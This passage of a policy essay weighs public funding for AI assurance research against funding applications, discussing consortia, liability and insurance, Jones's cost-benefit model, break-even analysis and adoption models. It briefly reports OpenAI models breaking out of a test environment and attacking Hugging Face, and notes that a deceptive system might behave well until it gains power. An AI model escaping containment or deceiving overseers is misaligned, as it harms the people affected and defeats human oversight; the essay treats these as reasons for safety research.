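Kraprayoon asks the US government to set up a research consortium under the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Companies would contribute access to their models and compute. In return they would get early access to the results, keep full commercial rights, and have publicly funded researchers work on their deployment problems. This is a sensible response to spillovers because the companies that benefit would share the cost, but they might steer the researchers towards problems they would have paid to solve anyway. He also proposes a fellowship for early-career researchers and for managers of small, fast grants. It would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants.

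Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* (2026) makes a similar case to Congress. The advocacy group published it after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The group asks Congress to set up and fund research programmes, without naming an amount, and to pass the Reliable AI Research Act. It welcomes DARPA's new AI Forge programme as a start.

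The group blames slow progress on competition between companies and on the difficulty of the research. Only the first is a market failure. Companies pay for very difficult research when they expect to profit from it, so difficulty is an argument for public money only where the company that solves the problem cannot keep enough of the benefit. The group also worries that the United States is speeding up its use of AI in settings as sensitive as intelligence work. If so, a lack of assurance is not holding those applications back, and the reason to fund assurance research there is to prevent harm.

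Public money might also replace money that companies would have spent. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that biotechnology research funded by the US National Institutes of Health produced more patents without crowding out private investment. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because drug companies can earn a great deal from patented discoveries, while the complaint about much assurance research is that nobody can earn enough from it.

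### Assurance as an industry

A British version of the argument treats assurance as a product to sell. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a Social Market Foundation paper, urged the UK government to help build an assurance technology industry. It proposed £10 million in seed funding from the AI Safety Institute's budget, and £50 million for prizes and other payments that depend on results. One suggested prize, worth £10 million, would reward methods that let a developer prove facts about a model to an auditor without revealing private data. The paper also called for a three-year plan for mandatory standards, which would require companies to buy assurance and so give investors a reason to fund its development.

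Their estimate of the market comes from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, which projected growth from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Sales would have to more than double every year. Karner and colleagues repeat the $276 billion figure, but they cite Kraprayoon for it, so theirs is not a separate forecast. The forecast also covers much more than assurance research, including security hardware and labels for AI-generated content.

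A market that large would undercut the second premise, because private investors should be eager to fund technology that could earn $276 billion a year. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways reply that companies hesitate to invest first because demand is still weak and they do not know what future rules will require. This is a good argument for temporary support that the government could withdraw once standards are in force and customers are paying, but it does little to justify funding research that will never have a customer, such as the study of how large numbers of AI agents behave together.

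### Making companies pay

If companies underfund assurance because they do not bear the full cost of harm, a government could make them bear it. Suppose that after a disaster a court would make each of the two racing companies pay 40, on top of losing the prize. Two careful companies, facing a one-in-ten chance of disaster, would then expect 45 minus 4, or 41 each. A company that rushed against a careful rival would raise that chance to one in five and expect 48 minus 8, or 40. It would therefore do better by being careful, and the same is true against a rival that rushes. Any payment above 30 would have this effect, without a subsidy.

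But a court cannot collect 40 from a company that owns only 20. If a company can lose only 20 and its rival is careful, it expects 44 from rushing and 43 from being careful, so companies race again. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and a large enough AI disaster could put any developer in that position.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. An insurer that covers the 40 and can see how each company behaves would charge 4 when both are careful and 8 when one rushes. Because the company pays in advance, out of money it has, it again has a reason to be careful, but only if the premium depends on how it behaves.

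Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could reduce the risk of AI catastrophes in this way, but not by default. He favours a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the major developers own together, called a mutual. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, also suggests a mutual, through which developers could set minimum standards and collaborate on safety research. A mutual could solve the spillover problem for research that mainly benefits its members. The five companies in the earlier example would gain 20 between them, so an insurer they all owned would have good reason to spend the 10. Insurers have paid for safety research in other industries, though Trout acknowledges that they have also underpriced risks to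 win customers and encouraged box-ticking.

Regulation could also shift the cost, by requiring companies to show that a system is safe before they sell it. This works well where a reliable test exists. Where none does, as Dahm thought was true of highly autonomous aircraft, the regulator has to ban the system or accept weak evidence. A ban would give companies a strong incentive to develop a test, but each might still wait for another to pay for it. Insurers have a similar difficulty, because they can't charge careful and careless developers different premiums until they can tell them apart. Liability, insurance and regulation can therefore replace subsidised testing of particular products better than they can replace research on methods that don't exist yet. Public research on those methods would make all three work better.

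### An increase or parity

None of these advocates asks for assurance to receive as much money as applications. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security, though he thinks the full programme needs new money. An agency already spending 5 percent of those funds on this work would then spend 10 to 15 percent, well below the one third that Bengio and colleagues proposed. Dahm's recommendation that the Air Force develop autonomy and verification in parallel concerned the timing of the work, not its budget.

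The argument also does not imply that assurance and applications should get equal funding. Suppose an autonomous aircraft costs 90 to develop and cannot fly until someone has spent 10 on a way to certify it. A funder with 100 who spends it all on the aircraft gets nothing that flies, and neither does one who splits the money equally, because the aircraft is then 40 short. If the costs were reversed, nine tenths of the money should go to assurance. Because applications depend on assurance, the assurance budget should not be zero, and the evidence of underfunding suggests that it should rise. How far it should rise depends on what the missing methods would cost and what they would make possible, which differs between applications. Equal funding could be reasonable for a programme in which certifying a system costs as much as building it.

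## The case for setting the amount by expected return

Many economists think the whole budget question depends on what the missing methods would cost and how much harm they would prevent. On this view, no ratio between assurance and applications is right in itself, and a funder should keep spending on assurance until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. Expected loss is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 trillion counts as $10 billion.

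### When the last dollar breaks even

Let x be spending on assurance research and L(x) the expected loss that remains after it. Society pays both, so the funder wants x + L(x) to be as small as possible. If returns diminish, the best level of spending is the one at which

−L′(x) = 1

Here −L′(x) is the expected loss that one more dollar would prevent. If it is 3, the funder should spend the dollar, and if it is 0.5, the funder has already spent too much. When the loss comes from a single possible disaster with damage D and probability p(x), the condition becomes −p′(x)D = 1.

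The right-hand side is 1 if the alternative is to leave the money with taxpayers. For an agency with a fixed research budget, the 1 becomes what its best unfunded application project would return per dollar.

Suppose an agency spends $4 billion a year on applications and $40 million on assurance research. The first $10 million of assurance research prevents $80 million of expected loss, and each further $10 million prevents half as much as the one before. The fourth $10 million therefore prevents $10 million of expected loss, and a fifth would prevent only $5 million. The agency is spending the right amount on assurance, even though it spends 100 times as much on applications. If it followed the one-third rule, it would spend about $1.35 billion on assurance to prevent at most $160 million of expected loss.

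With other numbers, the same gap would be a serious mistake. If every portion prevented ten times as much, the agency should pay for seven of them, or $70 million. The right budget would still not quite double, because returns fall so fast in this example. A funder who sees a very small assurance budget has good reason to look for cheap, unfunded projects. Finding them would be evidence of underfunding, while the size of the application budget is mostly irrelevant.

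### What a life is worth, and what it implies for AI

Applying the rule to deaths requires a dollar value for a life. *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, from the economist's newsletter Platypus Economics, explains how governments set one. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use a value of about that size, called the value of a statistical life. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million a life, which is well below that value. But $1.2 million is an average, and the marginal rule depends on what the next safety feature would save.

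The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI at least that high. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

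Jones then builds a model. An average person divides income y between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period lasting ten years in the baseline. The person chooses spending x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) the risk that remains, V the value of the rest of life and β a discount of 1 percent a year. At the best x, u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV, where c = y − x is what the person consumes. In words, the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less equals the value of the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys. This is the marginal rule again, with utility in place of dollars.

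Jones rearranges it into a formula for s, the share of income to spend:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

The calculation multiplies three quantities: the effectiveness of spending (η), which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent; the remaining risk (δ); and the value of the rest of a life in years of consumption (v). Jones takes 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ as cautious values. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so valuing the rest of a life at $10 million makes v about 180. The product is 0.018, or spending of about 1.8 percent of GDP.

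In the full model, Jones has to assume how the effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent. The baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. It also sets the starting risk at 1 percent and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes.

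| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
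| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Spending falls below the baseline when money is less effective, because people should keep more of it, and also when money is more effective, because they can finish the work for less. Evidence that assurance research works very well is therefore not always a reason for a larger budget.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including a starting risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Spending should be zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. From the baseline, either lowering the assumed risk to 0.1 percent or making spending a fifth as effective would bring the best amount to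 zero.

In January 2026, Jones told his business school's publication that he could not name the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB, 2026). One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. According to Platypus Economics, Jones has since taken leave to work at Anthropic, but he wrote the paper before he moved.

### Ten years of costs

By a simple calculation in dollars, the baseline spending in the March 2025 version of the paper costs more than it is worth, which matters for these results. A person who gives up 15.8 percent of $56,000 each year for ten years pays about $88,000 to reduce the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the rest of an average life at about $7.5 million by the time the danger arrives, so that reduction is worth about $25,000, less than a third of what it costs.

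The model appears to count ten years of results from the spending but only one year of its cost. This is clearest in Jones's test for zero spending, which multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of eliminating the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The product is 3, above the 1 needed to justify any spending. If society also pays for all ten years, the ten cancels out and the product is 0.3, so on the baseline assumptions the best amount to spend would be nothing.

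The case for heavy spending still holds after this correction if the danger is greater than Jones assumed. With ten years of costs included, a starting risk of 10 percent justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP, the same share that the paper obtains from a risk of 1 percent, and a starting risk of 5 percent justifies 8.3 percent. Jones chose 1 percent to be conservative, and he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Counting one future generation would also justify some spending at a 1 percent risk, though a little under 3 percent of GDP instead of 29.5 percent. The conclusion that society should spend at least 1 percent of GDP is therefore still defensible, but only if the risk is higher than in the baseline, future people are given some weight, or spending is more effective than the baseline assumes.

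The model covers any spending that lowers the risk, without specifying what the money buys, so its result also doesn't tell us what share should go to assurance. The Covid comparison uses economic activity that people gave up, which is more like slowing AI down than paying researchers to study it. Assurance research might deserve most of the money or very little of it, depending on how it compares with other ways of reducing the risk.

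### Growth, wealth and safety

Gan describes two other growth models that are closer to the choice between assurance and applications, because they divide researchers as well as income. In a 2016 model by Jones, researchers produce either ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), scientists work either on consumption or on safety technology. In both models, research shifts towards safety as society grows richer, provided that the value of an extra dollar of consumption falls quickly enough. A family values a second car less than its first, but it still greatly values living longer to enjoy both. On this reasoning, if AI makes people much richer, a share for safety that suits today's economy could be too low later.

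Delaying AI is also an alternative to safety research. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In an example from Platypus Economics, if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, people would be about 45 times richer after 40 years, but a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year would add up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe over that time. Someone who values each 10 percent rise in income equally might accept that risk, but someone who thinks the benefits of wealth level off should refuse it, unless AI would also cure enough diseases to make up for the danger. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"*, a forum summary of Jones's paper, extends the model to let people pause AI while they work on safety. It also allows for growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

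There is also disagreement about whether faster technological progress raises total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it can lower the risk when standing still is itself dangerous, for example when a society has weapons it cannot yet defend against. This would be a reason to count some application and capability research as risk reduction, and it makes the marginal return of assurance research harder to compare with theirs.

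This case does not depend on giving great weight to people who do not exist yet. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis alone justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this argument to one based on the distant future because that one would justify reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and a democratic government could not adopt that as policy.

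### Turning the question round

Break-even analysis calculates how much good a programme would have to do to be worth its cost, without estimating how much it will do. RAND (2025), an American non-profit research institute, published a report that October on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. In March 2026, RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* applied the same approach to research funding. According to Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion website, the study examines whether a major national investment makes sense under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

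Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion programme of assurance research, and expects AI to cause $1 trillion in losses over the period the research could affect. The programme breaks even if it prevents 1 percent of those losses, or $10 billion. In general, the break-even fraction is the cost divided by the expected loss, or C/L. The table shows the programme's net benefit for different expected losses and three levels of effectiveness.

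| Expected loss | Break-even fraction | Net benefit if it prevents 0.5% | If it prevents 2% | If it prevents 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | −$9.5 billion | −$8 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1% | −$5 billion | $10 billion | $190 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | $40 billion | $190 billion | $1,990 billion |

The government can reach $1 trillion in expected losses without assuming a catastrophe, since a hundred accidents costing $10 billion each would add up to it. A 1 percent chance of a single disaster costing $100 trillion would give the same figure. The estimate should exclude any harm that companies would prevent without the programme. If the programme has only a one-in-ten chance of producing a usable method, that method must prevent 10 percent of the losses, rather than 1 percent, for the programme to break even. Delay raises the threshold less. If all the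 losses fall ten years from now and the government discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the break-even fraction rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

A programme can pass the test and still be the wrong size. The first $2 billion of a $10 billion programme might prevent $18 billion of losses, and the other $8 billion only $2 billion. The whole programme would pass easily, with $20 billion of benefits, but the government would do better to stop after the first $2 billion. To find the right size, it would have to apply the test to each part separately, which amounts to using the marginal rule.

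### When accidents become normal

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) makes a related argument about ordinary accidents. He argues that countries and companies should aim for the largest net benefit from AI, meaning the gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. He doubts that careful design can remove those costs altogether. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee every way failures can combine. AI agents will often work inside such systems and act too fast for people to step in.

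Jackson describes four hypothetical futures between great abundance and catastrophe. In all four, advanced AI brings large benefits, but the type and scale of the harm differ. As accidents become more severe and spread more easily, a country's success depends more on its ability to withstand them. A country that adopts AI later but handles its risks better could end up ahead of one that adopted it first.

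Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each gain 100 a year from AI once they adopt it. The first starts at once but loses 40 a year to accidents, while the second, more cautious country starts two years later and loses 20. Their net gains are 60 and 80 a year, so the second country catches up eight years after the first started and then stays ahead. If the first country loses only 25 a year, the second takes 32 years to catch up. The result depends heavily on how much the second country gains from its caution, which Jackson assumes in the scenarios and does not measure.

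His argument does strengthen one part of the case for assurance research. If accidents destroy a fixed fraction of the value AI produces, a method that prevents a tenth of them is worth ten times as much when people use ten times as much AI. The right amount of assurance research would then depend on how widely people use AI, and a country that uses a lot of AI but develops little of it could have good reason to fund more assurance research than its own AI research budget alone would justify.

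But much of what Jackson recommends is preparation rather than research. He puts more weight on how people deploy AI than on how developers build it, and he wants individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government to prepare, much as they did for civil defence and terrorism. A power company that keeps a manual backup reduces the harm from an AI failure without any new assurance method. Such measures compete with assurance research for the same funding. They also leave less harm for it to prevent, so a country that recovers well from accidents should probably spend somewhat less on preventing them.

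### Guessed risks and unknown effects

The approach is less precise than it looks because its main inputs are guesses. A newspaper column carried by DT Next calls the extinction probabilities Jones gathered "estimates, or guesstimates". Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, as insurers do for car crashes. The value assigned to a life is less speculative, but agencies derive it from tiny risks. A person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death might not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. Jones partly accounts for this by making each dollar matter more as people have fewer left.

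The link between spending and safety is at least as uncertain. Economists have estimated the returns on research since the 1950s, and have traced public money for medical research to new drugs and fewer deaths. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* says the field cannot answer basic questions about what research spending produces, for whom, how soon and compared with what alternative. Assurance research is harder to judge than medicine because its main benefit is preventing accidents, which leaves no event to measure. Jones assumes the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, which no country has tried.

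Multiplying two uncertain numbers gives a result that is much more uncertain than either. If the expected loss could be anywhere from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and the $10 billion programme could prevent anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent of it, the benefit lies between $100 million and $1 trillion. An official who knows which answer the minister wants can find defensible assumptions that produce it. This is the best argument for a fixed share, such as one third. The share may be arbitrary, but everyone can see that it is, whereas a cost-benefit study can hide an equally arbitrary choice in its assumptions.

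Defenders of break-even analysis can accept that the numbers are uncertain and still find the thresholds useful, because a decision often depends only on which side of the threshold the losses fall. Suppose two officials agree that a $10 billion research programme would prevent 5 percent of losses. Its benefits would exceed its cost if losses were above $200 billion, so both officials should vote for it even if one expects losses of $500 billion and the other $5 trillion. A critic who wants to stop the programme has to argue that losses would be below $200 billion or that the research would be less effective, because uncertainty alone is not enough of an objection.

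The defence fails when the threshold falls in the middle of what informed people believe. If half of them expect the programme to prevent 0.2 percent of a $1 trillion loss and half expect 5 percent, a threshold of 1 percent is not enough to settle the decision. It does show that the government most needs to find out how well the research works, which it can sometimes do by funding a small version of the programme first.

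Suppose the programme is equally likely to prevent 5 percent of the losses, or $50 billion, and to prevent none. Committing the full $10 billion at once has an expected benefit of $25 billion, a net gain of $15 billion. The government could instead spend $1 billion on a first stage that reveals whether the research works, and the other $9 billion only if it does. This raises the expected net gain to $19.5 billion, because the government avoids spending the $9 billion on research that doesn't work. Bengio and colleagues' warning about starting late still applies, since losses continue while the government waits for the result. If the delay allows $9 billion of the preventable losses to happen, starting small is no better than committing the whole sum at once.

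## The case for putting applications first

People who want research money to go mainly to building and spreading applications start from the harm caused by delay. If an AI tool that would save 1,000 lives a year arrives two years late, 2,000 people die who could have lived. Supporters also argue that companies will pay for reliability because customers want it, that engineers learn most about failures once people use a system, and that a country which builds little AI will have little say over the rules for AI.

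The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of putting applications first. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research. He called the programme, the Genesis Mission, "the crown jewel of American AI for science", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*).

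Company leaders' position is less clear. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were among the companies that committed over $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026). Yet in September the heads of all three had asked the industry to slow down, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a company can want slower progress towards more capable models and still want scientists to use the ones it already sells.

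Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies need time to build products and reorganise work around them. They therefore want governments to help AI spread. They also want governments to spend more on withstanding AI's failures, which they call resilience. On a slide in a talk of the same name, Narayanan sums up their advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." He and Kapoor thus hold only part of the applications-first view.

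### Benefits that arrive late

When a regulator approves a faulty device, newspapers report on the victims, but people who die waiting for a good device rarely know that it could have existed. Supporters of applications think this makes officials too cautious. The 2,000 deaths in the example are as real a loss as deaths from an accident, and they amount to $20 billion at the $10 million per life that US agencies use.

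Caution can slow invention. Galasso and Luo found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after the prospect of broader product liability arose. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites their result in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* to warn that even the prospect of regulation could delay useful AI. But patent counts don't measure patients' health, so the loss to health could have been much smaller. The inventors were also responding to legal risk rather than a shortage of research money. A trusted way to show that an implant was safe might have reassured them, which would favor assurance research.

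Delaying an application also does no harm if the application does not work. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what they already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing and interpretability methods to become much better at catching such errors, but say "we are not there yet".

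Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a more surprising reply. In their model, the faster a new technology improves, the more slowly society should generally adopt it, provided that it could do large damage that people cannot undo. Each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one, which may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot go back. As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology when

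gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if trapped

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ the yearly rate at which a coming disaster would strike, and η the chance that the sector cannot switch back. With invented numbers, let the gain be 2 a year and the loss, added up over all later years, 500. If μ is 20 percent, λ 10 percent and η 50 percent, the expected loss is 5 a year and the sector should wait. It should adopt once μ drops below 8 percent. But if engineers find a way to make the technology easy to withdraw, so that η is only 5 percent, the expected loss is 0.5 and the sector should adopt at once. Research on how to withdraw AI systems safely could therefore bring applications forward.

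Faster improvement increases the loss from a permanent disaster without adding much to the loss from delay. Suppose a technology initially yields benefits at a rate of 1 a year and the future is discounted at 5 percent. If the technology improves by 1 percent a year, its future benefits are worth 25 today, and a five-year delay forfeits about 4.5. If it improves by 4 percent a year, the benefits are worth 100, but the same delay forfeits only about 4.9. Damage in the model grows with the technology's power, so the loss from a permanent disaster today would be four times as large in the second case.

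Supporters of applications can object that the technology in this model improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers improve applications by watching people use them, in which case delaying use would also delay improvement. The model also adds up benefits for a single representative household, so large gains later can make up for losses now, even though a patient who dies in the meantime never receives those gains.

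Even where delay does harm, a public funder has to ask which applications would not be developed without its money, because a company that expects to profit from an application does not need a grant. In about 2018 Geoff Mulgan, then head of the innovation charity Nesta, complained that governments had "been wholly hopeless in systematically doing R&D on AI for everyday uses" such as schools, taxation and health care (ITPro's *UK gov is making a "massive strategic error" on AI funding*). He wanted AI that served the needs of government, which companies may have little reason to develop on their own. The argument for public assurance research also relies on companies having little reason to do the work, so Mulgan's argument is a stronger reason to spend public money on applications instead than a general appeal to AI's benefits is.

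Everyday public uses still need assurance. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot, evidently released with too little testing, that told businesses to break the law. They also criticise governments for being so cautious that people take their tax and welfare questions to commercial chatbots instead.

### Whether reliability sells

A business that buys an unreliable AI system bears the cost of the system's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that people will stay in control of AI mainly through market forces, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry in safety and has done well commercially. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax,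 and Uber had to sell it. If companies learn from such examples, they will pay for safety research themselves, and a government that also pays for it will waste money.

However, customers did not do this alone. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which was a regulator's decision. The evidence also comes from only a handful of companies, and Waymo had other advantages, including a very rich parent company, Alphabet.

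Car crashes are also easy to notice, but buyers cannot see many other failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A buyer can check consistency in an afternoon by giving the system the same task 50 times. Robustness, or how well the system handles unusual conditions, is harder to check because the buyer has to create those conditions or wait for them. Predictability is whether the system can detect when it is likely to fail, and judging it takes a long record of warnings and results. Safety depends on how severe the failures are, and the worst may be too rare for any one buyer to encounter.

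If a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses, a buyer who uses it 1,000 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a bad failure. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the buyer would need about 30,000 uses without a bad failure. Ten thousand such buyers would have about 1,000 bad failures between them, but roughly nine in ten would have seen none and would have little reason to pay more for a rival system that fails a tenth as often. They also cannot assume that a newer model will be safer, because improving capability does not automatically improve reliability, according to the same paper.

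Buyers have still less reason to pay when other people suffer the harm. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) points out that developers are unlikely to bear its cost either. Acemoglu and Lensman add that companies may adopt AI in the wrong places as well as too fast. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so AI might spread early in a sector that should adopt it late.

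Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They name steamboats, mining and meatpacking as industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They add that market forces arguably failed in social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies avoid the kind of blame that follows a car crash. They propose regulation designed for each sector. The argument from demand gives public funders a good reason to leave everyday accuracy to companies and spend their own assurance money on rare failures and on harm to people who are not customers.

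### Learning from use

Developers often miss failures that look obvious afterwards. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers evidently had not expected people to have them. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with earlier scholars that people struggle to identify AI's risks before deployment. They also complain that safety researchers focus on what models could do and know strikingly little about how attackers actually use them.

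If this is right, assurance research done years in advance may focus on the wrong systems. The oldest work in Batarseh and colleagues' survey of assurance was on expert systems, which used hand-written rules and have little in common with modern language models.

Gans uses a simple model to show when officials should adopt AI quickly in order to learn about it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system yields a benefit of 10 a year but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 30, for a net loss of 20. Officials think there is a 35 percent chance that it is harmful, so they expect to lose 0.5 in the first year. If full use reveals any harm by the end of that year, they can withdraw the system. They then have a 65 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second year, worth 6.5. Adoption is therefore worthwhile, with an expected total of 6 over the two years, because officials learn from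 the first year whether to continue.

In symbols, officials who can withdraw a system should adopt it if the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where b is the yearly benefit, d the damage and δ the weight they give to the second year. In the example δ is 1 and the limit is 50 percent. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs he gives imply a plus.)

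If officials cannot withdraw the system, adopting it everywhere immediately becomes the worst of the three options in the table. The other two are adopting it in half of all places, which in the model gives a 50% chance of noticing any harm, and waiting a year for a laboratory test that catches half of harmful systems. Under either of these, officials adopt the system everywhere in the second year unless they have found harm.

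| First-year decision | Expected total if officials can withdraw the system | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | 6 | −1 |
| Adopt in half of places | 2.75 | 1 |
| Wait for the laboratory test | 3 | 3 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

Gans points out that Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay relies on what he calls lab learning, in which people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. He doubts that laboratories can discover everything. A test could show how a chatbot answers a student's question, but not how students would change their habits once they all had a chatbot.

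But people do not always notice harm in use either. If even full adoption reveals harm only half the time, its value to officials who can withdraw the system falls from 6 to 2.5, less than the value of waiting for the test. The sepsis tool could easily have caused unnoticed harm. A patient it missed would look like any other patient with sepsis, so somebody had to compare its predictions with patients' outcomes to find such cases.

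Learning from use is also a bad method when a single failure could do great harm, because people learn only after the harm is done. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work, as self-driving companies did over two decades. This is sensible, but it assumes that behaviour in minor tasks predicts behaviour in major ones. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they regard it as an important engineering problem. Research on detecting deception is assurance research, and it has to be done before such a system gains that power.

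They also expect most risks to come from deploying AI rather than developing it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against relying on that expectation, because it began in a test environment, where customers could not have discovered the problem first.

Gans himself thinks governments could usefully make lab learning more precise, since it may be the cheapest way to learn. In the example, a test that caught nine tenths of harmful systems instead of half would raise the value of waiting from 3 to 5.8, whether or not officials could withdraw the system. He also suggests public funding for a variety of AI designs, so that people have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. This would partly address the worry about studying the wrong systems.

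### Influence over the rules

Trump has said he does not want to give up America's edge over China (PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)), and Kratsios told Congress that the country's technological dominance "cannot be taken for granted". For standards, the argument is that the engineers who build a widely used system know it best, so their methods tend to become the starting point for everyone else's rules. A country without such engineers may have to accept standards that others wrote.

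Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI agree with this. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, argues that the West must keep control over AI's direction because AI is so unlike earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Ding's finding that a country's power depends heavily on how well it spreads inventions through its economy. Ding's finding would be a reason to favour applications over more capable models, but it has little bearing on assurance.

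Countries can also gain influence by setting rules and standards for AI. The European Union produces few of the leading models, yet companies that want to sell there have to follow its data protection law and its AI Act. Researchers who invent a good safety test also have a strong claim to help write the standard that uses it. Accidents can destroy an early lead. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power, whose dangers were felt locally and provoked a backlash that badly held the industry back in many countries. Their comparison leaves out military AI, where a government might well accept more accidents to stay ahead of a rival.

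Moving 2 percent of the $5 billion for AI-driven science to assurance research would also take only $100 million, and American influence can hardly depend on that. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027 anyway. A government can refuse to regulate AI and still pay for better ways to test it, so Trump's opposition to "any form of robust regulation" does not rule out funding assurance research.

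### How much assurance this view accepts

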